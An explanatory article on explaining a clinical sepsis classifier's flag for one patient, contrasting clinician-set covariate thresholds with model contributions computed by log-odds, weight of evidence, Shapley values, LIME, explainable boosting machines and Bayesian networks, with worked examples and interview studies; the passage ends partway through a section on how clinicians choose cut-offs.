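# Explaining a clinical model's flag for one patient with covariate thresholds set by clinicians

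## What does it mean to explain one patient's flag?

A diagnostic classifier is a program that uses a patient's hospital data to calculate a score for how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. When the score is high enough, the program sends the staff an alert, called a flag. Many such programs check for sepsis, which *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection.

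Suppose a doctor on a general ward receives a sepsis flag for a patient she had not been worried about. She has little time to decide on treatment. For patients who are not in shock, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend giving antimicrobial drugs, ideally within an hour, if sepsis is probable. If sepsis is possible, they suggest a rapid investigation first, then treatment within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely, they suggest withholding the drugs and monitoring the patient. She cannot tell from the flag alone which of these situations she is in, so she asks why the program flagged this patient.

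One kind of explanation lists the patient's clinical covariates, meaning recorded characteristics such as age, lactate or blood pressure, and uses cut-offs chosen by clinicians to mark each as supporting or contradicting the diagnosis. Although the list is simple to read, it is easy to misinterpret, because it involves two kinds of threshold and can seem to answer a question that it does not.

### Two sorts of threshold

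The operating threshold is the model score at or above which the program flags a patient. Lowering it raises sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags) but lowers specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag). According to the review *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, the right threshold depends on the care setting, resources and clinical priorities. Two hospitals that run the same program with different thresholds can therefore get different results for the same patient.

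A covariate threshold is a cut-off on a single measurement, such as a lactate of 2 mmol/L. It separates values that clinicians take to support the diagnosis from the rest. Comparing a patient's value with the threshold gives a threshold label of "supports", "contradicts" or, in some schemes, "neutral". A covariate can have a threshold whether or not the model uses that covariate as an input.

The table below shows an invented patient, aged 71. The model, also invented, gives this patient a sepsis score of 0.375, which is above its operating threshold of 0.30, so it raises a flag. The labels follow the simplest rule, under which any value on the normal side of its cut-off contradicts the diagnosis.

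| Covariate | Patient's value | Supports sepsis if | Threshold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 71 years | no threshold | none |
| Lactate | 2.3 mmol/L | above 2 | supports |
| Respiratory rate | 24 a minute | 22 or more | supports |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104 mmHg | 100 or less | contradicts |
| Temperature | 37.1 °C | above 38 or below 36 | contradicts |

The operating threshold and the clinicians' cut-offs have separate effects. If the hospital raises the operating threshold to 0.40, the flag disappears but every label in the table stays the same. If the clinicians instead raise the lactate cut-off to 4 mmol/L, a level that the Sepsis-3 task force also examined, the lactate label changes to "contradicts", but the score remains 0.375 and the flag stays. The last column doesn't depend on the model, so one could fill it in even for a patient whom no program had scored.

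The score of 0.375 can be read as a 37.5% chance of sepsis only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that among patients with a given score, the matching share have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Even with perfect calibration, 625 of every 1,000 patients with this score would not have sepsis, so a flag at this level is a reason to look at the patient but not a diagnosis.

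The patient is hypothetical, but the four cut-offs all appear in the Sepsis-3 paper. They come from criteria with different purposes. The respiratory rate and blood pressure limits belong to qSOFA, a quick bedside score used to identify patients with suspected infection who are likely to die or need a long stay in intensive care. Its third item is altered mentation. The lactate limit comes from the criteria for septic shock, where it counts only if the patient also needs drugs to maintain blood pressure despite adequate fluids. The temperature limits date from the 1991 criteria for the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). The Sepsis-3 task force unanimously judged it unhelpful to identify sepsis by two or more SIRS criteria. For screening with a single tool, however, SCCM now recommends SIRS, or one of three early warning scores, over qSOFA.

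The cut-offs have published sources, but none began as a test for sepsis that a single value could pass or fail. Singer and colleagues describe lactate as a sensitive but nonspecific sign of cellular or metabolic stress, and note that no gold-standard test for sepsis exists. The "contradicts" half of the rule has weaker support. The same task force warned that a patient's failure to meet two qSOFA criteria should not delay investigation or treatment. The invented patient meets only one of the two criteria in the table, and mental state is unrecorded. A doctor who delayed investigation or treatment because "contradicts" appeared beside the blood pressure would be using the cut-off in a way the task force advised against.

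### Explaining one prediction

Researchers divide explanations of a model into global and local ones. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all patients, for instance by ranking covariates by how much the model relies on them. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) illustrates the local kind with a model that predicts whether a driver will crash. The explanation takes the difference between one person's predicted probability and the average for everyone with a licence, and divides it among the person's characteristics.

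Each share is a contribution, the amount by which a covariate raised or lowered the score. Contributions are measured from a reference, which here is the average driver. The reference must be stated for a contribution to have meaning, because a lactate of 2.3 may raise the score relative to healthy adults and lower it relative to patients already in intensive care. There is more than one way to calculate contributions.

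The doctor on the ward needs a local explanation, one that covers her patient's flag. Lactate may rank first across a hospital's patients but contribute little to the flag for this one. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, but most of those explanations described the model in general.

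### What moved the model, and what points to the disease

When the doctor asks "why?", she may want to know what in the record led the model to 0.375, or what evidence there is that the patient has sepsis. The first question is about a calculation, and someone with full access to the model could in principle answer it without knowing any medicine. The second is about the patient, and it would make sense even if the model did not exist.

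*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a related distinction among methods for calculating contributions. Applicants who receive a decision from a model want to know what drove it, and perhaps how to change it, so they need an account of the model. Biologists who fit a model to gene-activity data want to find the relationship underlying the data. For that purpose, a different method recovered more of the true features in a sparse model, which relies on few of its inputs. The doctor's problem differs from the biologists' because she must weigh what one patient's values indicate about one disease, while they are looking for a pattern across a whole dataset.

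CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), a tool in actual use, shows how different the two questions can be. It is an early warning system for hospital patients who are getting worse, based on the premise that nurses chart differently when a patient worries them. Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, list its five groups of inputs: the content of nursing notes, the frequency of notes, the frequency of vital-sign measurements, the frequency of comments on vital signs, and medication administration. A correct explanation of a high CONCERN score might therefore be that nurses had measured the patient's blood pressure unusually often, whatever the readings were.

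That answer would explain the model well but describe the patient only indirectly. One physician recalled a patient whose score rose because staff had a lot to document for reasons unrelated to deterioration. Lactate is not among the five groups, so a raised lactate could be evidence of illness without being part of the reason for the score. A model can still help patients even though an honest explanation of its scores contains little physiology. In a trial of CONCERN across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others.

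The two questions can also have different answers when the covariate is familiar. According to the review of intensive-care models, lactate may reflect the severity of the illness, the response to treatment or the stage of the disease, and a covariate's importance to a model does not establish that it causes anything. A large contribution from lactate would show that the model responded to lactate, but the doctor would still have to find out why the lactate is high.

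### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. For a clinical model, a plausible explanation is one that agrees with what clinicians already believe about the disease. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing rationale unrelated to the model's actual computation. The judge then acts on a false belief about the basis of the prediction, which the paper suggests may be the worst case. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same worry about deceived users.

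The labels in the table are highly plausible, since a doctor would expect fast breathing and raised lactate beside a sepsis flag. Whether they are faithful depends on how the display presents them. Under a heading such as "this patient's values against our cut-offs", they describe only how the values compare with the thresholds, and each one is either correct or not. Under "why the model flagged this patient", the same labels are presented as an account of the model's calculation, although nobody consulted that calculation to produce them. They might happen to match it, but the model might equally have responded mainly to age, which has no label, or have treated a systolic pressure of 104 as a danger sign while the table shows "contradicts".

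Clinicians cannot detect this kind of mismatch by looking at the display. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking users, but to measure faithfulness they must test the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem for language models, because different indirect tests rest on different assumptions. Interviews with clinicians are therefore good evidence of what they want to see, but not of whether a display describes the model correctly.

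### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians mostly want local explanations. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, reviewed 22 studies of health professionals' views and found an emphasis on case-specific outputs and on which features mattered. Most of the studies were qualitative and came from high-income countries. In an early study, *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians in Toronto about imaginary alerts, including one for an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. The clinicians wanted to see the variables behind the prediction so that they could compare them with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed, and justify decisions to patients and colleagues.

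*Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of a tool for maternal health risk in Bangladesh, offers some direct support for showing cut-offs. Clinicians named the visual display of thresholds among the most useful aspects. Across three cases, 54.8% of responses expressed trust in the explanations for clinical practice, and another 31.0% expressed trust with reservations. But average clarity ratings were around 3 out of 5, and participants wanted basic facts that were missing, such as gestational age and obstetric history.

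Schwartz and colleagues had the advantage of studying a system in live use. They interviewed 17 clinicians, eight nurses and nine prescribers, who had used CONCERN for one to six months at two hospitals in the United States. The tool shows a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name. A click opens a dashboard that shows the relative importance of the five input groups for that patient, the documentation behind each group, and how the score has changed during the admission.

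Users of CONCERN asked for both global and local explanations. For the global explanation, one physician wanted to know which phrases counted and how many notes the tool looked back over. For the local one, another wanted to see "the vital signs or the whatever that is making the score change". Some users were content with less detail because they treated the score as one data point among many. Some wanted to be told what to do at a given score, which CONCERN does not offer. A few nurses had begun to adjust their charting, or said they would, to make the score match their own impression of the patient.

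None of the CONCERN interviewees asked unprompted for a measure of certainty, although they agreed when asked that an accuracy figure would help. The Toronto clinicians had wanted a measure of certainty. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, and some of them wanted one too, along with short, optional explanations that show trends and the patient's history. The Toronto and Australian studies used hypothetical scenarios or a prototype. People may request confidence figures when they imagine a tool, but check a real one against the patient, which is how the CONCERN users mostly judged accuracy. The samples are too small to settle this, and the CONCERN interviewees knew that their interviewer belonged to the team behind the tool.

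Many CONCERN users wanted to know the single feature or value that had turned the circle yellow or red. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this to a habit of thinking in rules. They object that many predictive systems have no such value, and that treating one as the cause would be inaccurate. A list of threshold labels still comes close to giving users that single value. A doctor who sees "lactate 2.3, supports" beside the invented patient's flag will readily conclude that the lactate triggered it, though the patient's age may have contributed as much to the score of 0.375.

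## How is a patient's score divided among clinical covariates?

For some models, simple arithmetic shows how much lactate contributed to the invented patient's flag. Logistic regression is the simplest case. The model multiplies each covariate by a fixed number, its coefficient, adds up the results on the log-odds scale and converts the total into a probability. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1-p), so an even chance has log-odds of 0 and anything less likely has negative log-odds. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds from any starting point.

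### When the score is a sum

Suppose the invented model is a logistic regression and the reference is a 60-year-old with a lactate of 1.0 mmol/L, a respiratory rate of 16, a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg and a temperature of 37.0 °C. The model gives this person log-odds of -3.0, or a probability of 4.7%. Each covariate's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the reference value.

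| Covariate | Patient | Reference | Coefficient × difference | Contribution | Threshold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 24 | 16 | 0.12 × 8 | +0.96 | supports |
| Lactate | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 × 1.3 | +0.78 | supports |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104 | 120 | -0.03 × -16 | +0.48 | contradicts |
| Age | 71 | 60 | 0.02 × 11 | +0.22 | none |
| Temperature | 37.1 | 37.0 | 0.5 × 0.1 | +0.05 | contradicts |

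The contributions come to +2.49. Added to -3.0, they put the patient at -0.51, which is a probability of 0.375.

Respiratory rate contributed most to the score, followed by lactate, and age contributed much less. Blood pressure is labelled "contradicts" because the reading of 104 is above the clinicians' cut-off of 100. It still raised the score by 0.48, because the score rises as pressure falls and 104 is below the reference of 120. The label and the contribution are both correct because they compare the reading with different values.

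The table also shows why it is hard to name one value that set off the flag, which is what many CONCERN users wanted. The operating threshold of 0.30 corresponds to log-odds of -0.85, and the patient's log-odds exceeded it by 0.34. There would have been no flag if any one of respiratory rate, lactate or blood pressure alone had been at its reference value. The three covariates are therefore equally good candidates for the cause, and one of them is labeled "contradicts".

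Clinicians may prefer contributions in percentage points, but these depend on the order in which the covariates are changed. If lactate is the first covariate changed from its reference value to the patient's, the probability rises from 4.7% to 9.8%, a gain of 5 points. If it is the last, the probability rises from 21.6% to 37.5%, a gain of 16 points. On the log-odds scale, lactate adds 0.78 in both cases.

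### The choice of reference

Suppose a hospital compares the same patient with a reference pressure of 100 instead of 120, perhaps because low readings are common on the ward. The contribution of blood pressure becomes -0.03 × (104 - 100) = -0.12, so the same reading now lowers the score instead of raising it. The model hasn't changed, and the patient's total score is still -0.51 because the reference patient's score is now -2.4 instead of -3.0.

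Many tools use a population average as the reference. In a logistic model, this is equivalent to entering each covariate's average in the reference column. The right reference depends on the comparison the doctor has in mind, so it can't be determined by calculation. A doctor on a general ward is probably comparing her patient with the others on the ward.

### Weight of evidence

The coefficients in the table describe the model. Another way of filling in the same column starts from the disease, by asking how much more often a finding occurs in patients who have it than in patients who do not. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey of the idea by a statistician who had used it as a wartime codebreaker, defines the weight of evidence that a finding E provides for a hypothesis H as

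$$W(H:E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. Good states the central property as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The initial log-odds, before anyone looks at the finding, come from how common the disease is.

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, illustrate this with influenza. If fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, fever doubles the odds of flu, and its weight is log 2, or 0.69. The weight is the same in January and July, although flu is not equally common in both. They consider it an advantage to separate the weight from the base rate, because people, including experts, often neglect base rates when they interpret a probability. When they interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who had tried a tool built on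 these weights, most could answer questions with it, but some still struggled with the idea of a prior probability.

Good prefers log-odds to differences in probability because equal differences can mean very different things. A rise of 0.25 takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.75, which is unremarkable, but it takes 0.75 to certainty and is impossible from 0.90. He also reports the unit that Alan Turing's group used, the deciban, which is about 0.23 on the natural-log scale. He considered it roughly the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive. By that standard, temperature's contribution of +0.05 in the table is too small to perceive.

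Choosing a reference is similar to choosing an initial probability. Good points out that in law and medicine it is often unclear what the initial probability refers to. For example, an accused person is much less likely to be guilty if we treat him as a random inhabitant of the world than if we know he lives in the village where the crime took place.

Weights of evidence show why a normal finding may barely count against a disease. For example, a finding with a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.95 is present in 20% of patients with the disease and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4 when the finding is present and 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 when it is absent. The second ratio is close to 1 because most patients in both groups lack the finding. The table compares this finding with one that is more sensitive and less specific.

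| Sensitivity | Specificity | Weight if present | Weight if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.95 | +1.39 | -0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | +1.10 | -0.69 |

Absence of the first finding reduces the odds by about a sixth, whereas absence of the second halves them. The simplest labelling rule would mark both absences as "contradicts". Good gives a similar example of a loaded die that lands on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, but any other face only multiplies them by 4/5.

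Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones put these weights to clinical use in 1984 with the Glasgow Dyspepsia system, GLADYS. *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) describes the system's explanation as a table showing the user which factors contributed to the conclusion and which conflicted with it. In related work, *Taking a calculated risk* (Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues, 1987) derived an index of the chance of an ulcer from only 14 simple questions.

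A table of this kind resembles a list of threshold labels, except that when a program reaches its conclusion by adding up weights of evidence, the entries are the calculation. Each entry also describes how often a finding accompanies the disease. If the weights are right and adding them is valid, the entries show both what changed the model's score and what the patient's values indicate about the disease.

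Adding the weights is valid only if, as Good states, the findings are independent of one another among patients with the disease and also among patients without it. Clinical findings often do not meet this condition. If two findings always occur together and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, the second adds no information, so the correct total weight is 1.10, but addition gives 2.20. For a patient whose initial odds are 1 to 20, the correct probability is 13%, but double counting gives 31%, which is enough to raise a flag at an operating threshold of 0.30.

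Statisticians have called the model that assumes independence "idiot's Bayes". Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) report in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* that early experiments using it to diagnose congenital heart disease in newborn babies were disappointing. A specialist hospital had to make a preliminary diagnosis from findings given over the telephone. Spiegelhalter and colleagues turned to a network that represented the physiology linking the findings.

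Another way to keep the sum correct is to condition each weight on the findings entered before it, as Alvarez-Melis and colleagues do. In the twin-findings example, the first finding then gets 1.10 and the second gets 0, solely because the doctor entered them in that order.

Caution is also needed when the probabilities come from a fitted model rather than from counts of patients. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) notes that a model's likelihoods may not match the true distribution of the data. If they do not, their log-ratio does not properly measure the evidence, even though it may describe the model well.

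### Shapley values

Many classifiers' scores cannot be written as a sum of separate covariate effects on any scale. In a model made of decision trees, for example, the effect of a raised lactate may depend on the blood pressure. A second invented model has only these two inputs, and the patient has a raised lactate and a low blood pressure. All figures are log-odds.

| Values given to the model | Output | Change from reference |
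|---|---|---|
| Both at reference | -3.0 | 0 |
| Patient's lactate, reference pressure | -2.4 | +0.6 |
| Reference lactate, patient's pressure | -2.6 | +0.4 |
| Both the patient's own | -1.0 | +2.0 |

The two changes add up to 1.0 when made separately but produce 2.0 when made together. The extra 1.0 is an interaction that belongs to neither covariate alone. Whichever covariate enters second receives it, so lactate gets 0.6 and pressure gets 1.4 if lactate enters first, while lactate gets 1.6 and pressure gets 0.4 if pressure enters first.

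The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for a problem in game theory, how to share a group's winnings among players who are worth more together than apart. One tries every order of entry and gives each player the average of what they add. For lactate this is (0.6 + 1.6)/2 = 1.1, and for pressure (0.4 + 1.4)/2 = 0.9. The two add up to 2.0, as they must. With n covariates, the Shapley value of covariate i is

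$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the full set of covariates, and S is any group of covariates without i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the covariates in S have the patient's values. The square bracket is the change in output when i is added to S, and the fraction is the share of all covariate orderings in which exactly the covariates in S come before i. With two covariates, S is either empty or contains the other covariate, and both fractions are 1/2.

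For the logistic model with the same reference patient, the Shapley formula gives the contributions in the first table, because each covariate adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of order. If the formula were applied to probabilities instead, lactate's contribution would be between the 5 and 16 percentage points calculated earlier. Two displays can therefore show different but correct Shapley values for the same patient and model if one uses log-odds and the other uses probabilities.

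v(S) is hard to define because a model needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the covariates outside S. It can take the missing values from a single reference patient, as here, or draw them from a large set of past patients and average the outputs. It can also draw them only from past patients who resemble this one on the covariates in S, which is similar to the approach in the 2019 paper on drivers and crashes. This last method avoids impossible combinations of values, but it can give credit to an input that the model ignores. For example, a heart rate of 130 makes fast breathing more likely, so learning the heart rate changes the expected score even if the model doesn't use heart rate in its calculation. This is a drawback for a doctor who wants to know what the model did, though the biologists in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* might prefer this method.

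The number of groups doubles with each added covariate. Five covariates give 32 groups, and 19 give more than half a million. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods that makes the calculation practical. One version samples the groups and estimates the values by regression. Another uses the structure of decision trees to avoid listing the groups.

Shapley values are needed because covariates interact, but an ordinary list of them doesn't show the interaction. A doctor who reads "lactate +1.1, blood pressure +0.9" cannot tell that half of the total arose only because the two occurred together.

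### LIME and its bins

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, replaces the classifier with a simple linear model that imitates it for patients similar to the one in question. It is of particular interest here because its output already contains cut-offs. For a table of patient data, the standard software works as follows:

1. It cuts each continuous covariate into bins. By default the edges are the quartiles of the training data, so each bin holds about a quarter of past patients.
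2. It creates artificial patients, 5,000 by default. For each one it picks a bin for every covariate, in proportion to how common the bins are, and draws a value from inside the bin.
3. It runs the classifier on the artificial patients and records the scores.
4. It recodes each artificial patient as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every covariate that falls in the same bin as the real patient's.
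5. It gives more weight to the rows with more ones, since these patients resemble the real one more closely.
6. It fits a weighted linear model that predicts the scores from the ones and zeros, and displays the largest coefficients as contributions.

A LIME contribution is the estimated effect of being in the patient's bin rather than another. The reference group is the artificial patients in all the other bins, though the display seldom shows this.

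Pan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Prediction Models Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, used LIME to explain models that predict whether a girl with signs of early puberty will have a positive hormone-stimulation test. The test is expensive and uncomfortable. They trained the models on 1,757 girls and 19 variables. For one girl, whose probability of a positive test was 16%, LIME listed a level of IGF-I (a growth factor) above 220 ng/mL and an age under 7 among the reasons for a negative prediction. Follicle-stimulating hormone above 2 IU/L counted towards a positive prediction.

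A clinician could easily mistake these for medical cut-offs, as with the IGF-I entry. Girls with the condition had higher IGF-I on average (about 318 ng/mL, compared with 231), so a level "above 220" seems an odd reason for a negative prediction. The 220 was probably the lower edge of a middle bin, and the summary left out the upper edge. If so, the girl's level was lower than many others in the data, and 220 reflects how IGF-I levels were distributed in that hospital's records. Pan and colleagues reviewed the explanations with endocrinologists to decide whether to trust the models. This tests whether the explanations are plausible, but reviewers who know the medicine can approve an entry like this one without knowing where its cut-off came from.

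A hospital could replace the quartiles with its own covariate thresholds, since the software accepts other bin edges. Lactate would have an edge at 2 mmol/L, systolic pressure at 100 mmHg, and temperature at 36 and 38 °C. The remaining steps stay the same. Each line of the explanation would then pair a cut-off that the clinicians recognise with a number from the model. In a line such as "lactate above 2: raised the score", the second half would be a finding about the classifier that the threshold label alone could not provide.

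The invented patient's pressure is 104 mmHg. If artificial patients above 100 average 125 mmHg and the rest average 92, LIME fitted to log-odds would give "pressure above 100" a contribution of about -0.03 × (125 - 92) = -0.99. The patient's reading contributed +0.48 against a reference of 120 and -0.12 against a reference of 100. The new figure is larger in magnitude because it describes everyone above 100, most of whom have healthier readings than this patient. Clinical bins would make LIME's sign match the label "contradicts", but they would do so by treating 104 and 140 as the same value.

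LIME and the versions of SHAP that sample depend on random draws, so a second run may list different covariates. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use Good's weight of evidence to measure how repeatable a method is. They run the method many times on one case and count how often it picks the same set of important covariates. Before any runs, they give a set of three a probability of 1/8, as if a coin toss decided whether each covariate mattered. If 90 of 100 runs then select that set, the weight of evidence for it is log 9 + log 7, or 4.1. A high figure shows that the method is repeatable, but a repeatable method can still misdescribe the model.

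### Explainable boosting machines

SHAP and LIME reconstruct contributions after the event, from outside the model. An explainable boosting machine makes this unnecessary, because its predictions consist of contributions from the start. The model has the form

$$\text{log-odds} = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

This model has a curve f for each covariate, where a logistic regression would have a straight line, and a surface for selected pairs of covariates. The training procedure builds each curve from many small decision trees. To explain a prediction, the software looks up the value of each curve and surface for the patient. In the example of lactate and pressure, measured from the same reference patient, it would list +0.6 for lactate, +0.4 for pressure and +1.0 for the pair. The +1.0 is the interaction that the Shapley values had divided between the two covariates.

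*Metabolomic Classification of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome via Explainable Ensemble Learning* (Yagin, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on blood samples from 106 people with the illness, which has no validated biomarker, and 91 healthy controls. The model's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random patient above a random control, was 0.940, against 0.931 and 0.929 for two less transparent tree-based methods. The intervals around the three figures overlap widely, which suggests that transparency did not measurably reduce performance in this dataset.

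The model relied mostly on pairs of substances. Pairs made up 14 of the 15 most important terms, and without any pairs the area under the curve fell to 0.882. The leading pair was proline with indole-3-lactate, although neither substance alone differed significantly between patients and controls (p = 0.78 and p = 0.24). This is a problem for any display that gives each covariate its own threshold, because a clinician would have learned almost nothing from a cut-off on proline alone. With 197 participants and no external validation, the particular pairs may not replicate in other samples, and the intervals for the models with and without pairs overlap somewhat.

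Yagin and colleagues also explain three individual predictions, two of them wrong. In a patient whom the model correctly scored at 0.912, the pair creatine and arachidic acid lowered the score more than any other term. In a healthy person whom the model wrongly scored at 0.789, the same pair was one of the two terms that raised the score most. The explanation of the false alarm is as faithful to the model as the explanation of the correct result, and a clinician who saw only the contributions could not tell which prediction was wrong.

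### Sorting the evidence in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network comes closest to the display in which each finding supports or contradicts the diagnosis. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. The network can include variables that nobody has observed directly, such as how well blood is reaching the tissues, and it can update the probability of a disease from any subset of findings the doctor enters. It represents the dependence between findings, so it can avoid the double-counting that occurs in idiot's Bayes.

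*An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) built on INSITE, the program that Suermondt and Cooper had tested. The method removes one finding at a time and recalculates the probability of the disease. A finding supports the result if removing it moves the probability back towards the average patient's, and conflicts with the result if removing it moves the probability further away. The method then drops the less influential findings, automatically adjusting the cut-off until at least half of the findings remain.

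The paper gives an example with six findings, in which the average probability is 0.097 and this patient's is 0.20.

| Finding removed | Probability without it | Direction | Kept in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | supports | no |
| 2 | 0.15 | supports | no |
| 3 | 0.27 | conflicts | yes |
| 4 | 0.11 | supports | yes |
| 5 | 0.21 | conflicts | no |
| 6 | 0.26 | conflicts | yes |

Kyrimi and colleagues measure influence by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. It gives more weight to a given change in probability when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The cut-off on this measure is 0.048, and finding 2 falls just below it at 0.047. The doctor would therefore see one supporting finding and two conflicting ones for a patient whose risk is twice the average. Each entry would be correct, but counting them would give the wrong impression of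 the patient's risk.

The clinical case is a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, within ten minutes of an injured patient's arrival. For one patient, the predicted risk was 11%, which was 14% higher than for an average trauma patient. The factors supporting the increase were at least 500 ml of fluids before hospital, a very low level of consciousness, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury. A systolic pressure of 168, the absence of a long-bone fracture and a lactate of 0.9 did not support it. Two further levels of explanation showed how the findings affected the prediction through tissue injury and blood supply to the tissues.

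Here, unlike in a threshold label, a factor "supports" the result if it moved this patient's risk in the same direction as all the evidence together. Had the overall risk been below average, the same high-energy injury would have been listed among the factors that did not support the result. No clinician had set a cut-off for any of these factors. The descriptions come from the model's behaviour, so they are contributions expressed in words.

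Removing findings one at a time can miss influential ones. If either of two findings is enough to establish a diagnosis and the patient has both, removing one changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the opposite approach, entering each finding alone, ignores the rest of the case. They accepted the risk of missing such findings because testing every combination takes too long in an emergency. For two covariates, the Shapley value is the average of the results from the two approaches. In the earlier example, lactate's 1.1 is halfway between 0.6, its effect when entered alone, and 1.6, the effect of removing it while the other covariate remains.

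Kyrimi and colleagues then tested the explanations with 16 clinicians, who each assessed ten real cases. The clinicians gave their own view of each case before seeing the model's prediction, which came with an explanation in half of the cases. In 71% of the 160 responses, the explanation contained at least half of the factors that the clinician had independently called important. The comparison did not penalise extra factors, so a longer explanation could match more of the clinician's factors without losing credit for the rest.

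The explanations did not increase clinicians' trust in the predictions (p = 0.82) or their ratings of the model's usefulness. With explanations, clinicians gave higher risk estimates for patients who had coagulopathy (p = 0.048), but their estimates for the other patients were no lower and their planned actions did not change. The clinicians were experienced, and early trauma care follows a fairly standard course, so there may have been little to change. The researchers also chose only cases that the model got right, as did Suermondt and Cooper in their trial of INSITE with 13 anaesthesia residents and medical students, where explanations reduced the number of assessments that gained a new wrong diagnosis from seven to one. Neither study could therefore show whether an explanation helps a clinician notice that the model is wrong.

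The clinicians found about 65% of the explanations clear. They liked the short list of supporting and conflicting factors, but several found the deeper levels too wordy. One asked, "Lactate 4.5 is non-supportive, 4.6 would be supportive?" In this kind of method, a measurement switches between supporting and conflicting at the value where removing it would not change the probability. Clinicians don't choose that value. It depends on the network and the patient's other findings, so it can differ between patients.

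## How do clinicians choose a threshold for each covariate?

Threshold labels use cut-offs that clinicians set in advance and apply to every patient. Clinicians usually start from a published cut-off, which most laboratory tests already have. Many tests have several conflicting cut-offs because they were derived for different purposes.

### Three kinds of cut-off

The limits beside a result on a laboratory report usually come from a reference interval. To establish one, a laboratory tests healthy people, at least 120 according to Gounden and Moodley (2025) in *What's in a number*, and takes the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of their results. That range holds 95% of the group, so 5% of healthy people fall outside it. Timbrell (2024) points out in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* that the more tests a doctor orders, the more likely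 it is that one comes back abnormal. With ten independent tests, 40% of healthy people would have at least one result outside its interval.

A reference interval describes healthy people only. A result outside it is unusual for a healthy person, but *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* stresses that diagnosing a disease requires data from patients who have it.

A decision limit is a value at which the risk of a bad outcome is high enough to justify a diagnosis or treatment. Gounden and Moodley's main example is diabetes. In 1979 an American expert group based its glucose limits on three fairly small studies that followed people for three to eight years to see who developed diabetic eye disease. In 1997 another panel lowered the fasting limit from 7.8 to 7.0 mmol/L. It kept the limit for the two-hour glucose drink test at 11.1 mmol/L because many large studies had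 already used that figure and changing it would have been disruptive.

Researchers can also fit a cut-off to a dataset. A common method tries every possible value and keeps the one with the highest Youden's index:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

The index is 0 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. It weights sensitivity and specificity equally, which few doctors would accept for sepsis, where a missed case can be fatal.

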